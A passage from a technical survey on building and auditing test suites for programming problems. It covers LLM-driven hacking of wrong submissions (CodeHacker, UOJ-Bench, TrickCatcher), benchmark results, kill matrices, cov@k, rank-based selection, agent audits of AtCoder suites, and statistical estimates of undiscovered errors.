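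He and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own earlier solutions. They made three training sets with one solution for each of 4,989 problems, using solutions that HardTests accepted, solutions that it rejected, or solutions picked at random. The share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved on a single attempt fell from 38.5% to 36.0% with accepted solutions, 34.0% with rejected ones and 32.8% with random ones. Accepted solutions worked best, but the quality of the tests doesn't easily explain why rejected solutions did better than a random mixture.

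The *CodeContests-O* experiment had a similar anomaly. The smallest CodeContests+ suites accepted more of the correct programs and rejected more of the wrong ones than the original CodeContests tests did, yet the model trained with them scored 26.5%, while the one trained with the original tests scored 27.1%. Differences of about a point in these experiments may therefore be due to chance.

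## Searching for an input that breaks a given program

An attacker reads one suspect program and looks for a legal input on which it fails. Contestants do this when they hack each other's programs, and language models can now do much of it automatically. Someone writing a test generator has to guess which mistakes programs will contain, while an attacker can look for them in the code. But the attacker has to start again with every new program.

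### From a line of code to a failing input

Suppose a problem gives a set of coin values, always including 1, and a target amount. The task is to print the smallest number of coins that add up to the target. This greedy program always takes as many of the largest coin as will fit:

```python
count = 0
for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
    count = count + target // coin    # as many of this coin as fit
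    target = target % coin            # what is left to pay
print(count)
```

A test author who thinks of real money may never catch the mistake, because the program gives the right answer for every target when the coins are worth 1, 5, 10 and 25.

The code shows where to look. The program never takes back a coin, so it fails when the largest coin leaves an awkward remainder. A simple way to arrange this is to use three coins, 1, b and c, with c larger than b, and a target of 2b, which two coins can pay. The attacker then works out the smallest values:

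1. The program must take c first, so c can't exceed 2b.
2. This leaves 2b − c, which is less than b. The program pays it in ones and uses 1 + (2b − c) coins in total.
3. That is more than two coins only if 2b − c is at least 2.
4. Since c is at least b + 1, the remainder is at most b − 1, so b must be at least 3.

If b = 3, c must be 4. For the coins 1, 3, 4 and the target 6, the program makes 6 as 4 + 1 + 1 and prints 3 as the number of coins, although 3 + 3 takes only two. With these coins it also fails on 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that.

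### How CodeHacker attacks a program

*CodeHacker* describes a system that automates this work. Its researchers collected about 6,000 programs that the CodeContests+ tests accept although the original judge rejected them. The system prepares its judging tools and then attacks:

1. A language model writes a validator and tries to fool it with an illegal input that it might accept and a legal one that it might reject. If either attempt works, the model rewrites the validator. This continues until several attempts in a row have failed.
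2. The model treats the checker the same way, using a wrong output that looks right and a right output that looks unusual.
3. An "analyst" agent reads the suspect program, runs it on small inputs and calculates such things as the number of operations in the worst case.
4. Three kinds of generator produce inputs: random stress tests, inputs that exploit the program's logic, and inputs that force hash collisions.
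5. The attack succeeds if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it correctly and the suspect program fails. Otherwise the model sees what went wrong and tries again, up to a limit of five rounds.

The first two steps found errors in CodeContests+. In one problem, memory blocks have sizes 2^b with b from 0 to 29, but the validator rejected b = 0, so no test could include a block of size 1. In another, the checker deleted spaces from the output before examining it, so it accepted phone numbers with stray spaces.

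A model that misreads the statement could still wrongly change a good checker. To reduce this risk, the system uses tiny inputs when it attacks checkers, makes the model explain each expected output, and has a second model review the result. People stepped in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. For example, a validator may have to confirm that a graph has a route that visits every point exactly once, which is itself hard.

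The stress tests are random, mostly large inputs from a generator that the model writes using only the problem statement. They exposed a program that relied on a number pattern guessed from small cases and failed at 998,787.

An attack on a program's logic uses its code to find an input that breaks it. In one Codeforces problem, a program must write a number N as the sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. The program under attack always prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. CodeHacker found that the fourth number repeats one of the others when N is 36, 40 or 44. For 36, the program prints 6, 10, 14, 6, but a correct answer is 5, 6, 10, 15.

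### Forcing hash collisions

Some programs compare strings by their hashes, which are numbers computed from the letters. To compute a common kind of hash, a program numbers the letters from a = 0 to z = 25, multiplies each number by a power of a fixed base, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. With base 31 and modulus 101, "id" gives 8 + 3 × 31 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 0. The hash of "aa" is also 0, so a program that uses this hash to count different strings would count the two as one.

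Real moduli are much larger. For a modulus near 4 × 10^9, CodeHacker generates random strings until two have the same hash. About 75,000 strings give an even chance of a collision, and about 155,000 give a 95% chance.

Searching for a collision with a modulus of 2^64 would require billions of strings, so the system calculates one instead. Two strings collide if the differences between their letters, each multiplied by the matching power of the base, add up to a multiple of the modulus. In the small example the differences are 8 and 3. Lattice reduction finds differences small enough to occur between letters, even when the modulus is huge.

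Both methods need to know the base and modulus, so a program that picks its base at random each time it starts is safe from an input prepared in advance. This kind of attack broke every submission that triggered it, but only about 0.4% of submissions did.

### What CodeHacker achieved

The share of programs that CodeHacker broke depended heavily on the model and on whether it reasoned at length before answering:

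| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.7% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

The specialised parts mattered less. GPT-5-Mini's score fell from 51.4% to 49.9% without the analyst, 50.1% without stress tests and 51.0% without hash collisions. Removing the repeated rounds lowered it the most, to 46.6%.

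The researchers added the successful inputs to the CodeContests+ suites for 2,000 problems. On the 1,000 problems without a special checker, the true negative rate rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, while the true positive rate barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.9%. On the other 1,000, the true negative rate rose from 84.0% to 96.1%. These gains were measured on the same pool of programs that the system attacked, so they would probably be smaller for new programs.

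The new tests lowered models' scores only slightly. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 83.3% to 81.6% with reasoning and from 61.9% to 59.7% without it. Qwen3-32B without reasoning dropped from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its previously accepted programs failed. Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 0.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-5-Mini to 0.2 behind, but these differences are too small to rank the two models.

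The tests may also help train models. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 122 of 287 AtCoder problems before training, 126 after training with CodeContests+ and 134 after training with the added tests.

### Scores from 2025 and newer results

In February 2025, language models seemed almost unable to do this task. Sinha and colleagues tested five of them on REFUTE, a set of 324 wrong Codeforces programs, after removing programs that were easy to break or had planted errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke about 9% of the programs, although it could solve an estimated 49% of the problems, based on its contest rating. Showing it a correct solution hardly helped.

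Random search did better when it had a reliable oracle. DeepSeek-V3, a much weaker problem solver, broke 4.0% of the programs by writing both a random generator and a slow, exhaustive solution. When it used the official solution instead of its own, it broke 15.1%. Across the models, about 30% of searches ended in a false alarm because the slow solution was wrong.

TestCase-Eval followed in June 2025, with 500 problems and 100,000 wrong human solutions from Codeforces. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* reports that the best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, exposed a given program's error with a single test 43.8% of the time. Two human experts, who worked on 20 of the problems, reached 93.3%.

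Reading the program helped the experts greatly, but the models apparently made little use of it. A single test written from the problem statement alone caught 56.2% of the wrong programs when the experts wrote it and 50.8% when Qwen3-32B did. Qwen3-32B did worse when it was given a particular program to break. The programs in that task were a selected sample and may have been harder, but the experts faced the same task.

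Two benchmarks from 2026 tested newer models. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, March 2026) uses 173 wrong programs that language models wrote for 76 problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The model being tested had to supply both a failing input and the right output, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 79.8% of the programs.

In June, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, introduced UOJ-Bench. It uses the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site where users can hack programs that have full marks. The site adds each successful hack to its tests and then reruns every full-mark program for that problem. UOJ-Bench has three tasks:

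- Solving: write a program for each of 672 problems.
- Hacking: find a failing input for each of 1,525 wrong programs. The standard tests had caught 479 of these, and only other users' hacks had caught the remaining 1,046.
- Repair: fix 716 wrong programs while changing no more than 10% of the code.

The best results on the five benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Date | Programs to break | Best model | Share broken |
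|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTE | February 2025 | human, hard to break at random | o3-mini | 9% |
| TestCase-Eval | June 2025 | human, rejected by Codeforces | Qwen3-32B | 44% |
| VIBEPASS | March 2026 | model-written, caught by official tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% |
| UOJ-Bench | June 2026 | human, caught only by hacks | GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| CodeHacker | July 2026 | human, missed by CodeContests+ | DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% |

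The task differs from row to row, so the scores don't track progress directly. REFUTE excludes the easiest targets, and CodeHacker allows several attempts. Still, GPT-5.2 broke well over half of the UOJ-Bench programs with one attempt each, even though those programs had passed every standard test. The scores from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, and even the models from early 2026 are no longer the strongest. None of the later studies repeated the comparison with human experts.

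Inputs that make a program too slow are still harder to find than inputs that make it give a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 broke 66% of the UOJ-Bench programs that gave wrong answers but 42% of those that exceeded the time limit. On TestCase-Eval, Qwen3-32B broke 52% and 21%, respectively.

### Breaking a program and solving the problem

Sinha and colleagues concluded that finding a counterexample can be harder for a model than solving the problem. UOJ-Bench points the other way:

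| Model | Problems solved | Broken, among programs caught by standard tests | Broken, among programs caught only by hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | not reported | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 52% | 38% |
| Kimi K2 | 21% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 31% | 20% |

The overall figures for GPT-5.2 follow from the paper's breakdown by difficulty. They contradict the claim in its summary that even the strongest models missed more than half of the errors that only hacks had caught.

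Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of problems and programs. Half of UOJ-Bench's problems are about as hard as the last problem of an international olympiad, so few models can solve them. But a program for such a problem can still contain a simple mistake, such as a number that overflows, which a model can exploit without knowing how to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro broke 30% of the programs for problems it couldn't solve and 60% of the programs for problems it could.

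On average, the twelve models tested on VIBEPASS solved 63% of the problems and exposed 61% of the wrong programs. The two rates were much further apart for individual models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems but exposed only 69% of the wrong programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 74% and exposed 80%.

The main difficulty was finding the error. On average, 86% of the models' inputs were legal, but only 64% made the wrong program give a different output from the correct one. The average success rate fell from 61% to 50% when the models weren't told that the program was wrong and had to decide that first. Someone who builds a test suite by trying to break accepted programs usually doesn't know whether a given program is wrong either.

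Repairing a program takes partly different skills from breaking it. Among the 216 programs in UOJ-Bench's harder repair task, Gemini 3 Pro fixed 42 that it couldn't break and broke 37 that it couldn't fix. It may fix a familiar mistake by applying the usual correction, without working out which input triggers the mistake.

### Errors in programs with full marks

Xu and colleagues also tested programs that had full marks and no known error. They ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, ten times on each of 4,854 programs drawn uniformly from UOJ's accepted submissions. The model found inputs that broke 200 of them, or 4.1%.

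A second sample, of 5,060 programs, favoured problems with many past hacks. Ten attempts per program broke 5.3% of the programs, and more attempts raised the share above 10%. The errors were unevenly spread across problems. On about 20 problems, the model broke more than a tenth of the full-mark programs. A builder can use such results to find the test suites that need work.

UOJ's own system confirmed the new failures. If a new input had also broken the official solution, administrators would have had to investigate the input or the problem. Some of the programmers received automatic messages about the hacks and corrected their code.

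Repeated attempts find many errors that one attempt misses. Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of 100 sampled programs when it had up to 100 attempts at each, compared with 44% of the full set on the first attempt. In a test with GPT-OSS-120B, ten rounds with feedback from failed attempts did about as well as ten independent attempts, so CodeHacker's repeated rounds may have helped mainly by giving the model more tries.

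This approach misses some errors. In one case, 100 attempts failed to break a program that merges the edges of a graph and later divides by a value accumulated from many of them. The program calculates modulo 998,244,353, so the division fails only if the accumulated value is a multiple of that number. An attacker has to construct a graph that produces such a multiple, because an ordinary edge case won't.

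### Attacking without a reference solution

CodeHacker and UOJ both have a trusted solution to compare with. TrickCatcher, which Liu and colleagues presented in the 2025 paper with the 5, 5, 7 example, needs only the problem statement, the suspect program and the existing tests:

1. A language model reads the statement and the program and repairs any error it sees. Repeating this up to ten times produces several variants.
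2. TrickCatcher discards the variants that fail an existing test.
3. The model writes an input generator from the statement, and TrickCatcher runs it.
4. TrickCatcher runs the suspect program and the variants on each input. If any variant disagrees with the suspect program, the most common of the differing outputs becomes the expected one.

The last step ignores the majority output because variants often contain the original program's error. Suppose ten variants receive the input 5, 4, 8. Seven still check only whether the sum is 17 and print "yes", while three compare the sorted numbers and print "no". A majority vote would accept the wrong answer, but TrickCatcher reports a failure with the expected output "no".

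This rule can also report a bug when the program's output is correct. One variant shown in the paper prints "yes" for any sum of 17 or less, and it passes all four existing tests. On the input 1, 1, 1, the suspect program correctly prints "no". If only this variant's output differs from the program's, TrickCatcher takes "yes" as the expected output and wrongly reports a bug.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 366 wrongly accepted programs from TrickyBugs. The table compares it with an older method in which the model writes the programs from the statement alone and a majority vote decides the output. Both used ten generated programs:

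| Method | Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | C++ | 15.5% | 60.8% |
| TrickCatcher | C++ | 29.4% | 69.6% |
| Older method | Python | 23.2% | 70.3% |
| TrickCatcher | Python | 29.1% | 77.8% |

Precision is the share of reported failures that are real. Both rates count tests, whereas a program counts as broken after a single real failure, so the share of programs that TrickCatcher broke could be higher or lower than its recall of 29%.

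Much of the improvement came from making inputs legal. When GPT-3.5 wrote inputs directly, 40% were illegal. Switching to a generator raised precision on the C++ programs from 47% to 70%. Like the models on TestCase-Eval, GPT-3.5 gained little from seeing the suspect program, which raised recall from 26% to 29% but lowered precision from 76% to 70%.

The variants don't have to be correct on every input. On TrickyBugs, 23% of the variants that gave the correct expected output for a real failure were wrong on some other input.

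False alarms are a bigger problem when most of the programs being tested are correct. On correct programs from HumanEval, TrickCatcher with ten variants raised an average of five false alarms per program, all because of wrong expected outputs. The older method raised 28, mostly because of illegal inputs. On wrong programs, a stronger model improved both precision and recall. With five variants on HumanEval problems, TrickCatcher had a precision of 91% and a recall of 44% using DeepSeek-V3, compared with 84% and 36% using GPT-3.5. Even so, a builder should confirm each expected output before adding the test to a suite.

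### When an attack is worth its cost

General tests should come first, because they take little compute and catch most wrong programs. On TestCase-Eval, 20 tests that Qwen3-32B wrote from the problem statement alone caught 95.7% of the wrong programs. Attacks on individual programs make sense for the programs that pass them, especially in a benchmark or a contest final, where each verdict matters.

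Xu and colleagues estimate that attacking all of UOJ's roughly 100,000 yearly submissions would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging. They consider this unsustainable. But their estimate of $1 per program is for a search with around 20,000 attempts, and a search with fewer attempts costs far less.

At the paper's prices and average lengths, one attempt by GPT-OSS-120B costs about $0.0006. Ten attempts at every submission would cost about $630 a year, not counting the time to run the inputs. In the uniform sample, this is about 15 cents per wrong program found. One attempt by GPT-5.2 costs about 20 cents, so one attempt at every submission would cost nearly $20,000. A builder can start with GPT-OSS-120B and save GPT-5.2 for the programs that matter most.

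A failed attack is only weak evidence that a program is correct. If 5% of accepted programs are wrong and an attack breaks 60% of those, about 2% of the programs it doesn't break are still wrong.

The inputs may also break only the programs they were built to attack. In the problem about four different numbers, CodeHacker's tests are 36, 40 and 44. Another contestant might always use 6, 10 and 15, with N − 31 as the fourth number. That program makes the same mistake, repeating a number when N is 37, 41 or 46, but it passes all three tests because its constants differ.

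The remedy is to expand each failing input into many similar inputs. Here, one file with every N from 1 to 100 would catch both programs. For the coin problem, a generator could produce many coin sets of the form {1, b, c} and pair each with every small target. A test-suite builder can also have agents write tests without seeing the programs to be tested, as Xie and colleagues did.

CodeHacker's results suggest that some inputs designed to break one program also break others. On the problems without a special checker, the added tests caught about three quarters of the wrong programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests, while the best single model broke 65% of its targets. Combining attacks from several models could also explain the difference.

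## Checking whether the finished suite is strong enough

A true negative rate doesn't show which tests reject the wrong programs, or how close a suite came to accepting one. A builder needs the result of every test on every wrong program to see either.

### The kill matrix

A kill matrix has a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. An ordinary judge stops at the first failure, so the builder has to rerun each program on the whole suite to fill in the matrix.

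The example below comes from *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A window of fixed width slides along a list of up to a million numbers, and the program must print the smallest and the largest number in the window at each position. From 96 wrong programs, Luo and colleagues picked eight whose failures on the ten official tests differ:

| Program and its mistake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
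|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an array about half the necessary size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: ignores the newest number in the window | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: too little space for the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: leaves out numbers it still needs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E: resets a pointer at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
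| F: a lookup table with 18 levels instead of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G: a lookup table with 19 levels instead of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H: mishandles the first number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A row of zeros would mean that the suite wrongly accepted a program. It nearly accepted C and G, which each fail only one test. Without test 8, the suite would accept G, whose table works for windows of up to 524,287 numbers. A long list doesn't expose the bug unless the window is also wide, so the builder can add several tests with very wide windows.

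Test 5 kills none of the eight programs, so it may be redundant or may target a mistake that none of them contains. Tests 1, 4, 7 and 8 together kill all eight, so they would work as a reduced suite for these programs.

### Coverage by k random tests

The measure cov@k is the share of wrong programs that k tests, picked at random from the suite, can be expected to kill. Suppose j of the suite's m tests kill a certain program. There are C(m, k) ways to pick k tests, and C(m − j, k) of them contain none of those j. The program therefore counts

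1 − C(m − j, k) ÷ C(m, k)

and cov@k is the average of this value over all the wrong programs.

With m = 50, j = 2 and k = 10, the fraction is (40 × 39) ÷ (50 × 49) = 0.64, so the program counts as 0.36. A program that only one of the 50 tests kills counts as 0.2, and one that 25 tests kill counts as more than 0.999. If these three are the only wrong programs, the suite has a cov@50 of 100% but a cov@10 of 52%.

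In the sliding-window example, cov@3 is 59%. Three tests picked at random would miss about three of the eight programs on average, even though four well-chosen tests kill them all.

Cov@k makes suites of different sizes comparable. A suite of 200 tests may catch more programs than a suite of 50 only because it is larger, and comparing both at k = 50 removes that advantage. If cov@k is still rising when k reaches the full size of the suite, more tests of the same kind would probably catch more programs. If it levelled off long before, the later tests mostly repeat the earlier ones.

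### What the rank of the matrix says

Luo and colleagues use the kill matrix to work out how many wrong programs and how many tests are enough. Their answer to both is the matrix's rank, the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. Counting columns the same way gives the same number.

One example has four programs and four tests. Test 1 kills program 1, test 2 kills programs 2 and 3, test 3 kills programs 1, 2 and 3, and test 4 kills program 4. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so the matrix has rank three.

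The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed to kill every program in the matrix. If we choose as many independent columns as the rank, every other column is a weighted sum of them. A program that passes all the chosen tests has zeros in their columns, so it has zeros in all the others too, and no test in the suite kills it.

Fewer tests may be enough to kill every program. In the small example, tests 3 and 4 do so. In the sliding-window example, four tests kill all eight programs, even though the matrix has rank eight.

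The argument applies only to the programs in the matrix. A new program might pass tests 1 and 2 but fail test 3, and a builder who had removed test 3 as redundant would accept it. The rank is also not an exact count of distinct mistakes. A program that fails tests 1 and 2 may have a mistake that no other program has, yet not raise the rank because its row is the sum of two other rows.

Luo and colleagues used the rank to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for methods of generating tests. They selected its wrong programs like this:

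1. Drop every problem in which a single test kills all the wrong programs.
2. Drop every program that fails more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would catch it.
3. Drop the problem if the rank of the remaining matrix is below five.
4. Keep as many independent rows as the rank, choosing programs that fail on different tests as far as possible.

For step 4, the overlap of two programs is the number of tests that both fail divided by the number that at least one of them fails. The rows 0 0 1 and 0 1 1 have an overlap of one half. Replacing the second row with 0 1 0 reduces the overlap to zero. Finding the best set takes too long, so the selection program, WrongSelect, starts with a random set and keeps making the swap that lowers the average overlap the most. When no swap helps, it starts again from another random set. It keeps the best result from all the starts.

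TC-Bench has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, less than 2% of the submissions that Luo and colleagues collected. They tried five methods of generating tests with 13 language models. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with the method of HardTests, killed 63.0% of the wrong programs. These are the results for that model:

| Method | Wrong programs killed |
|---|---|
| The model writes inputs and outputs | 23.7% |
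| Generators and one model-written exhaustive solution | 30.8% |
| Inputs from the model, outputs by vote of its own solutions | 36.0% |
| LiveCodeBench's generators and a correct solution | 62.1% |
| HardTests' generators, validator and a correct solution | 63.0% |

Having a correct solution made the largest difference. Without one, many tests had wrong expected outputs, and the researchers discarded any test that rejected a correct program. For some problems, no method worked. In one, each input must be a particular kind of connected graph, and no method produced a legal input.

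The 63% is not an estimate of how many wrong programs such a suite would catch in practice. On a sample of 100 problems, LiveCodeBench's method with the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 caught nearly all of the unselected wrong programs but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Most wrong programs in an ordinary collection contain common mistakes that are easy to catch, so a suite can score well while missing the rare ones. A builder who reports a rate should therefore say how the wrong programs were chosen. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

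Luo and colleagues gave each method between one and five times as many tests as the problem's rank, which is usually below 20. The first doubling brought the largest gain, and results began to level off at about three times the rank.

### Agents that audit official suites

Another way to check a suite is to write a second one independently and see what it catches. Xie and colleagues did this for 106 AtCoder problems of medium difficulty, using coding agents, which can run programs and revise their work. For each problem, an agent received the statement and one accepted human solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs. It never saw the official tests, the official verdicts or the programs under audit.

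The attacks in the previous section start over for each program, but here the same inputs are used for every program. Codex, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, took a median of 13 minutes per problem. The other four agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, both with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The researchers ran the inputs on up to 200 accepted C++ programs per problem, 20,375 programs in all. They determined each expected output by a vote among the outputs of eight accepted human solutions. A language model wrote a validator for each problem from the problem statement alone, and the researchers used a validator only if it accepted every official input and rejected an empty one.

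Codex's tests made 746 programs fail that the official tests had not exposed as giving wrong answers or crashing. The researchers then removed the doubtful cases:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The official tests do catch the program, as too slow | 10 | 736 |
| The failure doesn't recur reliably | 7 | 729 |
| A larger vote sides with the program | 125 | 604 |
| The output is within the rounding tolerance | 15 | 589 |

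Nearly all of the third group came from one problem, where the vote among the eight solutions chose an output that most other accepted programs did not produce. This made 123 programs look wrong. The researchers compared those programs with all 200 sampled for the problem and cleared every one. Without that check, the bad vote would have inflated the final count by a fifth.

Of the 589 programs, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. They came from 74 of the 106 problems, and few were near copies of each other. Some fail on tiny inputs. In a problem about repeated pieces of a string, one program prints 0 for "aa" when the correct answer is 1. It handles the first row of its table separately and doesn't update the best length there. Another program makes a table one cell too short and crashes on the input 3, 2, 2. Testing every small input, as described in the section on random and exhaustive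 generation, would have exposed both.

Each of the five agents confirmed between 514 and 597 wrong programs, and together they confirmed the 906 mentioned in the first section. Codex found 130 that the others missed, and the others found 317 that Codex missed. Running several agents is therefore worthwhile, even though their totals may be similar.

To reach the combined figure of 906, the researchers dropped 1,094 other programs because every input that made them fail was illegal. None of these came from Codex's list of 589. Without a validator, the audit would have more than doubled its count. Some of the dropped programs may still be wrong, since nobody looked for legal inputs that would make them fail, so 906 is a minimum for this sample. It doesn't give a rate for AtCoder as a whole, because the sample contains only the first programs for each problem, which make up 8.9% of the accepted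 C++ programs.

Finally, one of the researchers checked 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none, which puts the share of false findings below about 2%.

The agents' suites also had to catch errors that AtCoder already knew about. The researchers used 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected and that at least one of the compared suites exposed through a wrong answer or a crash:

| Tests | Known wrong programs killed |
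|---|---|
| Official suites | 93.6% |
| The five agents' suites | 91.9% to 93.2% |
| Random inputs, as many as the agents wrote | 82.7% |

The official suites score below 100% on programs they once rejected mainly because the comparison ignores time-outs. About nine tenths of the programs they seem to miss still fail an official test by running too slowly. The inputs in this comparison didn't have to pass a validator, but few were illegal, at most 3.8% for any agent and 1.7% for the random inputs.

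The official suites caught 1,136 rejected programs that Codex's suites missed, so replacing the official tests with an agent's would let incorrect programs pass that are now caught. Adding the agent's tests to the official ones catches those 1,136 as well as the 589.

### New problems without official tests

AtCoder's problems are older than the models, so discussions of them may have been in the training data. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026. Every method that needed a language model used Claude Opus 4.8, whose declared training cutoff is January 2026.

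The wrong programs came from language models. Of 1,964 attempts, 596 compiled and passed the sample tests, and 63 of these gave a wrong answer or crashed on a legal input from at least one of the methods. The table gives cov@k for each method:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22.3% | 57.0% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| CodeContests+ | 20.5% | 53.1% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
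| Mutation in the style of EvalPlus | 12.3% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 71.1% |
| Mutation as in CodeContests | 7.5% | 24.6% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| Simple random generator | 17.5% | 26.5% | 37.7% | 45.3% |

A single random input caught almost as many incorrect programs as a single input from the agent. As more inputs were added, the agent's kept catching different programs, while the random ones caught few new ones.

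The agent caught 60 of the 63 wrong programs, or 95.2%, but this overstates the share it would catch in general. A program entered the pool only if at least one method had exposed it, so the pool excludes wrong programs that every method missed. This didn't favour the agent in particular, since the other methods together caught all 63.

The sample is also small. With 50 inputs, the agent's lead over CodeContests+ was 14.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 33.1. With 20 inputs, the interval includes zero. The researchers also had to rebuild the older methods, and some versions differ from the originals. For example, their version of CodeContests' mutation could start only from the sample tests because the new problems had no others.

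The methods had similar numbers of inputs, but the agent took about 30 steps per problem, while the simple random generator and the EvalPlus-style mutation each needed a single request to the model. To separate the effect of running as an agent from the model's ability, Xie and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro both as an agent and with a single request, on 62 wrong programs for 19 of the problems. With 50 inputs, the agent caught 90.3% of the wrong programs and the single request 66.5% on average.

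The single request produced more maximum-size inputs than the agent did, so a lack of large inputs doesn't explain its weaker result. But the model couldn't run anything or correct its mistakes. Mixing inputs from four separate requests, still 50 in total, raised the share to 79.0%, and the remaining gap to the agent could be due to chance. A builder who can't run an agent can therefore get part of the benefit by combining inputs from several requests.

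Random tests can be better when a suite has very few inputs. On 24 problems from TestCase-Eval, which uses wrong programs written by people, a single random input caught more of them than a single input from the agent. The first random input caught 65% of everything that 20 random inputs caught, compared with 32% for the agent's first input. After the fifth input, each additional agent input caught another 2.6% of the wrong programs on average, compared with 0.4% for each random input. Random inputs probably catch the common mistakes right away and then keep catching the same ones.

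Not every builder can use the method, because it needs accepted solutions to vote on the outputs. The researchers also excluded problems with several right answers.

### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

Every figure so far counts wrong programs that some test has exposed. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme proposed estimating the rest with methods from ecology. A forest survey that has found many insect species only once has probably missed others, but few are likely to be missing if it has found each recorded species many times.

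For a test suite, each wrong program can play the part of a species and each test the part of a trap. Let Q1 be the number of programs that exactly one test kills and Q2 the number that exactly two tests kill. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao then estimates how many more programs further tests of the same kind would kill:

undiscovered wrong programs ≈ Q1² ÷ (2 × Q2)

Suppose a builder runs 50 random tests on 1,000 accepted programs, and 40 programs fail at least one test. Of those, 12 fail exactly one and 6 fail exactly two. Chao's formula gives an estimate of 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12 more wrong programs that passed all 50 tests. This estimate is a lower limit on average, so the true number may well be higher.

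A similar estimate applies to a single program being tested by a fuzzer. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of the next input producing a new behaviour, such as a new path through the code, is about f1 ÷ n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f1 is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If 100,000 inputs produced five such behaviours, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. A first failure would also be a new behaviour, so if no input has failed yet, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next one will.

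That chance depends on the generator. Suppose we use lists of 100 random numbers to test the largest-run program that starts its best total at zero. Nearly every list uses all four of the program's branches, so after a thousand lists no branch has occurred just once and the estimate is zero. This is almost exactly right, since a list from this generator exposes the error about once in 10^30 attempts. But the program is still wrong, and the estimate doesn't show that the generator hardly ever produces the inputs that expose the error.

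Böhme tested the estimates with the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs. Ten runs on each program gave estimates of the same order of magnitude, and the errors shrank as the runs went on. The estimates were often far off in the first hours, partly because AFL changes how it chooses inputs as it learns, whereas the formulas assume this stays fixed. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that later research found existing methods considerably underestimate the risk that remains after this kind of fuzzing.

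The strongest evidence against relying on these formulas for a kill matrix comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants* (Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues, 2024), which applied twelve estimators to program mutants from ten large Java projects. To check the estimates, three of the researchers spent six months examining 1,016 mutants that had survived the projects' own tests and deciding whether any test could kill each one. They found that only 42 were impossible to kill.

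None of the estimators was reliable. The best one agreed with the manual results on three of the ten projects. The estimates also changed when the researchers counted whole groups of tests as single tests, although that doesn't change how many mutants can be killed. But examining 100 randomly chosen surviving mutants by hand was enough for an estimate within 2% of the true value.

Mutants differ from the programs people submit, so the formulas might do better on real submissions, but nobody seems to have shown this. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) consider the reliability of ecologists' formulas unsettled even for code coverage, where they are more widely used. Their *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* sets out a plan for testing the formulas on artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance.

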